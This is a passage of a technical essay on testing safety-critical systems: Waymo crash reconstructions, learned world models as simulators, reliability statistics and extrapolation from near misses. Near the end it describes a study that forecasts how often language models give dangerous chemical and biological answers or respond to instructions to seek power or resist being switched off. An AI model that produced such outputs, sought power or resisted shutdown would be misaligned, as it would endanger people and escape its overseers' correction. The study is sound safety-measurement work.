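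In the Chandler simulations, too, the other vehicle never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. Scanlon and his colleagues considered this generally pessimistic, because real drivers often react at the last moment. Other gaps probably made the system look better. The records had little information about surrounding traffic, so most simulations had no parked vehicles blocking the view or cars in the next lane preventing a swerve. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level.

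Timing matters a lot in the responder cases. At 20 m/s, a half-second error in the time of the other car's turn changes the available distance by 10 m, which can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. The five repeated runs don't test the effect of such errors because they all used the same reconstruction. The researchers acknowledged that some results were close to the boundary and suggested varying the uncertain speeds and positions in future work.

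The road was dry in every crash in the study with a recorded road condition. Like the 99 dry stops, the study therefore provides no evidence about wet roads, and its 82 per cent avoidance rate for responders can't be applied to Chandler's occasional storms.

Comparing the system with the original drivers can also overstate its advantage, because the data include only drivers who crashed. Another human in the same situations would probably have avoided some of the crashes too. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline, a simulated attentive driver called NIEON. Over 16 conflicts from the reconstructed crashes, Waymo's system removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and NIEON 84 per cent. According to Waymo, the NIEON simulation keeps the system's own behaviour up to the start of the conflict, so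 the comparison covers only the emergency response. A human who had been driving faster beforehand might have done worse. The nine-point difference is encouraging, but it comes from only 16 events and relies on the same reconstructions.

### Crashes that nobody recorded

Engineers can add dangerous events to a recorded scene instead of waiting for them to happen. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reconstructs the surroundings from ordinary drives and puts other road users on a collision course with the tested car. It describes an earlier benchmark, NeuroNCAP, which also altered reconstructed scenes and showed that driving systems with good open-loop scores could still behave unsafely in an emergency.

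The street in such a test is copied from a real one, but somebody chose the oncoming car's path. If the tested system hits the car, engineers can replay the encounter, check that a real car could have moved that way, and repeat it on a test track with a soft dummy. Avoiding 95 of 100 invented cars doesn't show that the system would avoid 95 per cent of real ones, because the invented cars aren't a sample of real traffic. The 99 matched stops supported a probability only because the next stop came from the same source as they did.

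## Testing inside a world model learned from data

The physics simulators described so far use laws of motion that people wrote down. A *learned world model* is instead a neural network that engineers train on recordings to predict what happens next. It can imitate things that are hard to capture in equations, such as a towel being folded or a crowd crossing a road. But an auditor can't look up physical parameters in it, such as the friction of wet asphalt, as they could in a physics simulator.

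### From one prediction to a whole test

The training data are recordings of what a robot or car observed, together with the actions it took. Write *o*₁, *o*₂, … for the observations, such as camera images, and *a*₁, *a*₂, … for the actions. The network *f* predicts the next observation from everything up to that moment:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ; *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring each prediction closer to what the recording shows next. Engineers can then use the network to test a *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's or car's actions:

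1. They give the policy a real starting image, and it outputs an action.
2. The world model generates the next image from the starting image and the action.
3. The policy responds to the generated image with another action, and the cycle repeats.
4. When the episode ends, a person or a program judges whether the policy succeeded.

Such a run is called a *rollout*. After the first step, both networks work from generated images, so errors can build up. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error in an object's position by *g* and adds a new error of 1 cm. After *n* steps the error is (*gⁿ* − 1)/(*g* − 1) cm, or *n* cm if *g* = 1. After 50 steps the error is about 10 cm for *g* = 0.9, 50 cm for *g* = 1 and 11.6 m for *g* = 1.1. The one-step error is the same for all three, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy over a long rollout.

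Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a network the first 50 positions of a simulated planet and let it generate the next 50 from its own output. Small early errors grew so fast that the predicted orbits often ended with the planet falling into the sun or flying off to infinity. In training, the network had received only correct past positions. When the researchers added random noise to those positions, it learned to predict well from a slightly wrong past, and its orbits stayed much closer to the true ones. Too much noise made the predictions worse again.

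Adding noise during training doesn't help with situations missing from the recordings. Suppose a world model has learned braking only from dry roads. Given an image of wet asphalt, it may generate a sharp, convincing video of a car stopping within 35 m when the real car needs 60 m, with no sign in the video that anything is wrong. A physics simulator with the wrong friction value makes the same mistake, but a reviewer can see that value and question it.

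Recordings that include rain can also mislead. If drivers slow to 12 m/s in the wet, they stop within 6 + 18 = 24 m, which is shorter than the 35 m they need from 20 m/s on a dry road. A world model could learn to associate wet roads with short stops. A safety test usually needs to work out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws a general distinction between this and predicting from patterns in data.

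### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can make accurate predictions even if its internal model of the environment is poor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They converted taxi rides into sequences that gave the origin, the destination and then each turn, and trained networks to predict the next turn without access to the map. One training set used the shortest routes, another used routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third used random walks.

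All the networks almost always proposed a legal turn, but this is a weak test. The researchers showed why with a game like Connect Four, played on a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Columns are rarely full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore added a *compression* test. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The last four columns of the table give the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

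| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so replacing 1 per cent of turns affects roughly a third of routes. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

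Vafa and his colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the false streets and flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

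*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) partly overturned this conclusion for the random-walk network, finding that it had a good map and used it. The network had a pattern of internal activity for each intersection, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped in the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination, the network usually output the turn that would be right from there.

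The network failed because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such cases made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. Continually reinforcing the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The two networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, did have poor maps. The same method reliably located the taxi at only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one network and 17.1 per cent in the other.

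The choice of test routes also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used deeper networks and picked origins and destinations that required no longer planning than the training routes. This avoids mistaking a planning failure for a fault in the network's map, but the results don't cover longer journeys.

For someone using such a network as a simulator, an illegal turn is equally wrong whether the network has a bad map or has lost track of its position, but the cause affects how to fix it. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more of the long, unfinished rides. That would be sensible for a network that loses track of its position, but it might not be enough for one that never learned the map.

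### Orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn a physical law that it didn't need in order to predict well. They simulated 10 million planetary systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

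Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output this force, then had a program search for a formula that matched its outputs. If the network had been relying on Newton's law, the formula should have been easy to find. Instead, five samples of planetary systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. The search method worked, since it found the right law when the researchers applied it to a predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

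Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the positions were fed to the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate the force.

Liu's team then trained networks on plain coordinates, with noise. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time Δ*t*:

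*next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²*

A network limited to two positions represented the force almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. A network with 100 positions represented the force less well (about 0.9) but captured the shape of the elliptical orbit (about 0.998). This second network seems to have fitted a curve to past positions and continued it, much as Kepler did before Newton.

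The network with 100 positions also predicted the orbits more accurately. An engineer who chose a world model by its prediction error would therefore pick this network, even though it represents force less accurately. That choice works until something pushes the planet onto a different ellipse, because the positions from before the push no longer fit its orbit. Liu and colleagues expected the force-based network to do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. In a driving simulator, the equivalent of the push might be a swerve that no recorded driver made.

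### Robots in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting world model takes camera images and a planned series of arm positions, and generates what four cameras would show. The researchers checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot.

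For familiar conditions, the researchers ran eight versions of a policy on 80 scene-instruction combinations, in simulation and in reality. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and the simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, so they were not reliable estimates of how often the robot succeeds.

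To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers edited the starting image and rebuilt the edited scene with real objects. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an object the policy had never handled. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the new objects the most. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The simulator's predictions of how the policies would compare with one another were good for the cloth and the toys. With new objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

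These conditions were outside the policies' training data but perhaps not outside Veo's, since a large collection of ordinary videos probably includes many soft toys and teacups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Veo can test a policy on conditions missing from the policy's training data, but much weaker evidence about how well it simulates events missing from its own.

The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both failures happened again with real props. But the researchers gave examples without rates, so we can't tell how many real hazards the simulator would miss, which is the number a safety claim depends on.

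They acknowledged that contact with small objects is still difficult, objects sometimes appear from nowhere, and consistent episodes of a minute or more are not yet possible. The low simulated success rates don't provide a safety margin, because the simulator's errors can favor the policy as well as count against it. An error that spoils a good grasp makes the policy look worse than it is, but the same kind of error could make the scissors vanish and hide a hazard.

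In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a world model for driving built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can explore. The Waymo model produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Clips like these show the range of what the model can generate, but a safety claim would also need matched trials.

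### Events that no fleet has recorded

Supporters of generated scenes can point out that collecting 99 real encounters with elephants is impractical. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to a more ordinary case in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief. They say that a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle should test it in rare and dangerous situations, and that simulation is often the only practical way to do that at scale.

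The same brief concludes that no existing benchmark is good enough to judge a world model for safety-critical use. Older benchmarks such as VBench measure how good a video looks. Newer ones, including VideoPhy and PhyGenBench, test physical common sense, and leading systems still break basic physical rules. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs a company that develops world models, so the criticism is unlikely to come from dislike of the technology.

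Zhang and colleagues also warn against using the same world model to train a policy and to test it. Suppose the model lets cars brake at 6 m/s² on wet roads when the true figure is 4. A simulated car travelling at 20 m/s then stops within about 43 m, including 10 m covered during the reaction time. A policy trained there may learn to keep a gap of 45 m, and it will pass every test in the same simulator. On a real wet road, the car would have 35 m left to brake after the reaction time and would hit a stationary obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. More tests in the simulator would make the score look more convincing without revealing the error. Buyers can't easily avoid this problem, because the most useful simulator for a vehicle often belongs to the company selling the vehicle.

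### Asking for a region of validity

Engineers built compressed models of environments from measurements well before the current wave of world models. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that developers should state in advance how wrong a prediction may be, as these engineers do.

A *reduced-order model* describes a complicated physical system with a few numbers. Ghosh's main example is a data centre, where about 100 sensors measured the air temperature. The temperatures rose and fell together in a few regular patterns, so ten numbers or fewer could describe the whole room. Engineers used these numbers to predict how the room would respond to a change in the cooling. Before each prediction, they calculated a bound on its error. The bound was a few per cent for conditions within the range they had measured and about 10 per cent outside it, though larger errors were possible in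 particular spots. They trusted the predictions for only some tens of seconds.

Ghosh uses this to derive an acceptance test for critical systems such as power grids. For every action it proposes, a world model must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't. A model fails if it makes a confident prediction outside its region of validity. Ghosh knows of no learned world model that passes.

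The comparison makes the older method look somewhat better than it is. A few patterns described that room well, but Ghosh acknowledges that such methods break down for many strongly nonlinear systems. Engineers also had to calibrate the method separately for each building, and they validated it in a single facility. A street with pedestrians is a much harder problem, and demanding the same kind of bound there would exclude every learned world model for the foreseeable future, along with most physics simulators. In the earlier example, the 99 dry stops gave a margin for dry roads, but nobody had a bound for ice.

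Ghosh's test is also meant for systems that act on a prediction immediately, whereas a test engineer usually has time to check it. If a simulated car hits a simulated elephant, the engineer can investigate, and a false alarm only takes up some of the engineer's time. If the car avoids the elephant and the company counts that as evidence of safety, nobody has a reason to check the result.

So the demand is too strict when the aim is to find failures, but at least a weaker form of it is reasonable when a company claims safety. The company could state the conditions in which it has compared the world model with real events, and exclude simulated successes in other conditions from its safety figures. It could still use the whole range of generated scenes to look for failures.

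### A checklist for learned simulators

A reviewer can ask for five things, using the braking car as a guide:

1. **Held-out real events.** Keep whole drives out of the training data, including some of the rarest available. Start the world model from the first few seconds of each, feed it the recorded actions, and compare outcomes such as the stopping distance. Single frames from drives used in training are too easy a test, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same.

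2. **Action sensitivity.** Start twice from the same scene and change only the action. From 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² should stop the car within 35 m and braking at 4 m/s² within 60 m. If both videos show roughly the same stop, the world model is continuing a familiar scene and largely ignoring the brakes. Include actions that the recorded drivers rarely took, and check some of them on a track.

3. **Conservation laws.** Objects shouldn't appear or vanish, and a collision shouldn't create momentum. If a car at 20 m/s hits a stationary car of the same mass and they lock together, they should move off at about 10 m/s. A video in which both leave at 15 m/s has added half as much momentum again. This check catches only some errors, since a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on ice breaks no conservation law.

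4. **Disagreement between separately trained world models.** If four predict a stop within about 35 m and a fifth predicts 58 m, somebody should investigate before using any of the results. Agreement is less informative. Five world models trained on the same dry roads may all predict 35 m in the rain, which is why Ghosh calls the spread of their predictions "a diagnostic, not a certificate".

5. **A stated domain.** Write down the weather, speeds, objects, actions and length of rollout that the real comparisons covered, and the version of the world model, since further training can change any of its predictions. Eight-second comparisons don't support a claim about a one-minute task.

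## Calculating what a finite number of tests supports

Engineers who distrust a simulator can test the real system, but they must decide how many tests are enough. Even in the best case, where every test is a random draw from the conditions the system will later face, a practical number of tests can support only limited claims about its reliability.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the braking car fails any one emergency stop with probability *p*, and that one stop has no influence on the next. It then passes *n* stops in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent *confidence bound* is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

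*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 stops without a failure, the bound is 0.0003. A fleet that makes a million emergency stops a year could have that failure rate, which would mean about 300 failures a year.

If the car fails once, the engineers add the probability of exactly one failure to the left-hand side:

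*(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05*

The solution is about 4.7/*n*, so a single failure raises the bound by more than half.

| Failures seen | Bound | Bound for 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.00047 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 0.00063 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 0.00078 |

The bound means that a car with a failure rate above 0.0003 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing every run without a failure. People often read it as a 95 per cent probability that the car's rate is below 0.0003, but that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. The calculation also requires the runs to be separate, as with the 99 matched stops.

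### One failure in a billion hours

Rearranged, the formula gives the number of tests needed to support a claim, *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of tests. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years.

Aviation authorities do ask for this level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in airliners. The strict limit is understandable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from any one system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

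In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined the obvious ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. One copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but few teams could afford to test more than ten.

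Engineers also hoped to predict a program's reliability by testing it, fixing each bug that appears, and fitting a curve to the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging, and on the fitted line each fix cut it to about a quarter. The program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes if the line is right, but the method would still fail because finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

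Redundancy works well for hardware, so engineers also tried having three teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this happens partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

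Testing can miss this dependence. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who took that result as evidence of independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

Tests can more easily support reliability claims for systems that act rarely. A reactor's emergency shutdown system only has to work when something else has gone wrong, so a tester can run many years' worth of demands in a few weeks. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying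 Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no other knowledge should believe after watching a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. They used Bayes' rule, which combines a *prior*, meaning a belief held before the test, with the evidence from the test:

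1. Start by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible.
2. At rate λ, the chance of *t*₀ clean hours is e^(−λ*t*₀). The updated belief about λ therefore has density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favours low rates.
3. At rate λ, the chance of surviving *t* more hours is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the updated belief gives

*P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of survival is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

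With this prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that λ is below 3/*t*₀, so the popular reading of the confidence bound is right in this case. But few engineers would find a thousand failures an hour as plausible as one failure in a thousand hours, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that the prior was unrealistic. They therefore considered a tester who starts with some confidence in the system, watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure, and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the tester must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

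### Miles without a death

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, it would have to drive

*3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles*

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs much more. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, a test with an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

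Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's reported mileage without a human driver adds up to about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Federal estimates put the American traffic death rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and closer to 1.1 in 2025, so the zero-failure requirement is now between 250 and 272 million miles. If Waymo's miles included no deaths, they would be just about enough to meet it.

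The record does include one death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. It would be unreasonable to blame the Waymo, but the national rate includes every death regardless of fault. That rate also counts each death only once, however many vehicles were involved, so attributing this one entirely to Waymo's miles somewhat overstates Waymo's rate. With one death in 271 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.75 per 100 million, well above the human rate. Average human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, and the difference between one and three could easily be luck.

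For less severe outcomes there is far more evidence. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Its published reductions imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | 95% bound on Waymo's expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 209 |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 94 |
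| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Death (US average rate) | about 3 | at least 1 | at least 4.7 |

In the first three rows the bound is far below the benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference. Even the three serious crashes are enough to show a reduction of at least 86 per cent, if the benchmark is right. In the last row the bound is above the benchmark, so there are not yet enough miles to tell whether these cars kill fewer people. It is still reasonable to expect that they do, because fewer serious crashes should mean fewer deaths.

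The benchmark is Waymo's own estimate, so an outside check is useful. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities combined, the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin their crash rate was higher than that of humans. A combined figure can hide a city where the system does worse, so a claim about any one city needs enough miles driven there. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the comparison with a national death rate is rough.

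At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, driving Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. But the 11 billion figure assumed a car only 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Suppose instead that the car's true death rate is 80 per cent below a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. Two deaths in 525 million miles would put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the car's death rate at the human rate, and the fleet would have about an 87 per cent chance of driving that far with no more than two deaths. Waymo could drive what remains of the 525 million miles in little more than a year.

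That calculation treats the fleet as one unchanging system. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for someone whose only evidence is accident-free distance, provided that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Engineers nearly always have other evidence, and there are three well-developed ways to use it.

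### Using a prior belief cautiously

Before the 10,000 braking tests, the engineers may already have a proof about the controller, or a long record of similar products. Bayes' rule can use this evidence, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to reason from a partial belief instead. An expert might be 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and have no view about how bad it is otherwise. The cautious course is to assume that, if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then about 1 per cent, a thousand times worse than the expert's figure.

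Tests help a great deal here, because a system that fails every time can't pass 10,000 of them. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the partial belief with the test results and then takes the most pessimistic prior that fits the belief. Suppose the engineers have a certain confidence that the car has no fault at all that matters in these conditions. If it does have one, the worst case after 10,000 clean stops is a failure rate of roughly one in 10,000, which is low enough to survive the tests fairly often and high enough to matter. The calculation gives these upper limits for the chance that the next stop fails:

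| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Chance that the next stop fails, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 36,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 2.7 million |

Without any prior knowledge, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. The improvement therefore comes from the prior confidence, which needs its own justification. A track record provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone who started with no prior knowledge should give the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight fault-free projects would justify 90 per cent confidence, and 98 would justify 99 per cent. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

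### Testing the hard cases on purpose

Testing at random wastes most of the effort on easy cases. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 happens on wet asphalt with worn tyres, and the car fails in 1 per cent of those stops and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 stops would include about 10 on wet asphalt with worn tyres, and probably no failures.

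With *importance sampling*, they choose the hard cases far more often than these occur in use, and then correct for having done so. Each result gets a weight:

*weight = (share of such cases in use) / (share of such cases in the tests)*

If half of the 10,000 tests are hard cases, each hard case has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary case has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The engineers would expect about 50 failures among the 5,000 hard tests. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests, 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001, which equals the true rate.

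This works only if the engineers know where the failures are and how common those conditions are. If the hard combination actually makes up one stop in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. A single failure among the ordinary cases would have a weight of 2 and add 0.0002 to the estimate, twenty times the original total. Even if all 5,000 ordinary tests pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary stops is 0.0006, twice the bound from 10,000 random tests with no failures. Hard cases are often easiest to stage in a simulator, and then the calculation must also include the simulator's error.

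### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A pass or fail result gives engineers very little information. If they also record how close the car came to the obstacle, they can use the nearest misses to estimate how often it would collide. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. Companies test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions.

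A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produces a refusal today may produce dangerous instructions on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the bad output the query's *elicitation probability*, *p*. It can be one in a million, in which case ordinary testing would almost certainly record a pass. Their method forecasts the highest *p* among a large number of queries:

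1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries in use.
2. Measure *p* for each. For one exact harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate *p* from the probabilities that the language model assigns to each word. For any harmful answer at all, they have to sample many replies and count.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
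4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.
6. Convert the forecast score back into a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far tail has roughly this shape. In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log₁₀ *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose this factor is two-thirds:

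| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who looked only at the replies to the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong. The zero-failure bound would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3 per cent, but the tester could not tell from this bound that one query in 100,000 readily produces the bad output.

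The risk can also be high when no single query is likely to elicit a bad output. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk.

For the main experiments, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the aggregate risk. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were:

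| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 300 times |

The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of 50 on average. But 72 per cent were within a factor of 10, so the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were more accurate with larger samples. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, they were within a factor of 10 in 86 per cent of cases.

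The direction of the error matters more for safety, because a developer who underestimates a risk is falsely reassured. Even the better method, the line, underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

The exact-sentence experiments were convenient, but an attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies and looked for a telling keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested 100,000 sets of standing instructions that might make an AI model seek power or resist being switched off. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not reflect what it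 does when it can act freely.

The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the line over the last three. Butler and Finelli's warning about voting programs also applies here. An experiment can show that a formula fails in the range tested but can't show that it holds beyond that range. The tail might bend if, for instance, a few very unusual queries work by a different mechanism from the ten used to fit the line. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt.

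### When the count starts again

These calculations apply only to a system that stays the same throughout testing. Suppose the braking car fails on its 7,000th test, the engineers fix the software, and the car passes the remaining 3,000 tests. The new software has passed only 3,000 tests, so its bound is 3/3,000 = 0.001. Reporting one failure in 10,000 tests, or none because the bug is gone, would wrongly count tests of the old software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only purely statistical evidence against this is a long run without failures after the fix. In some large systems, after many years of repairs, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

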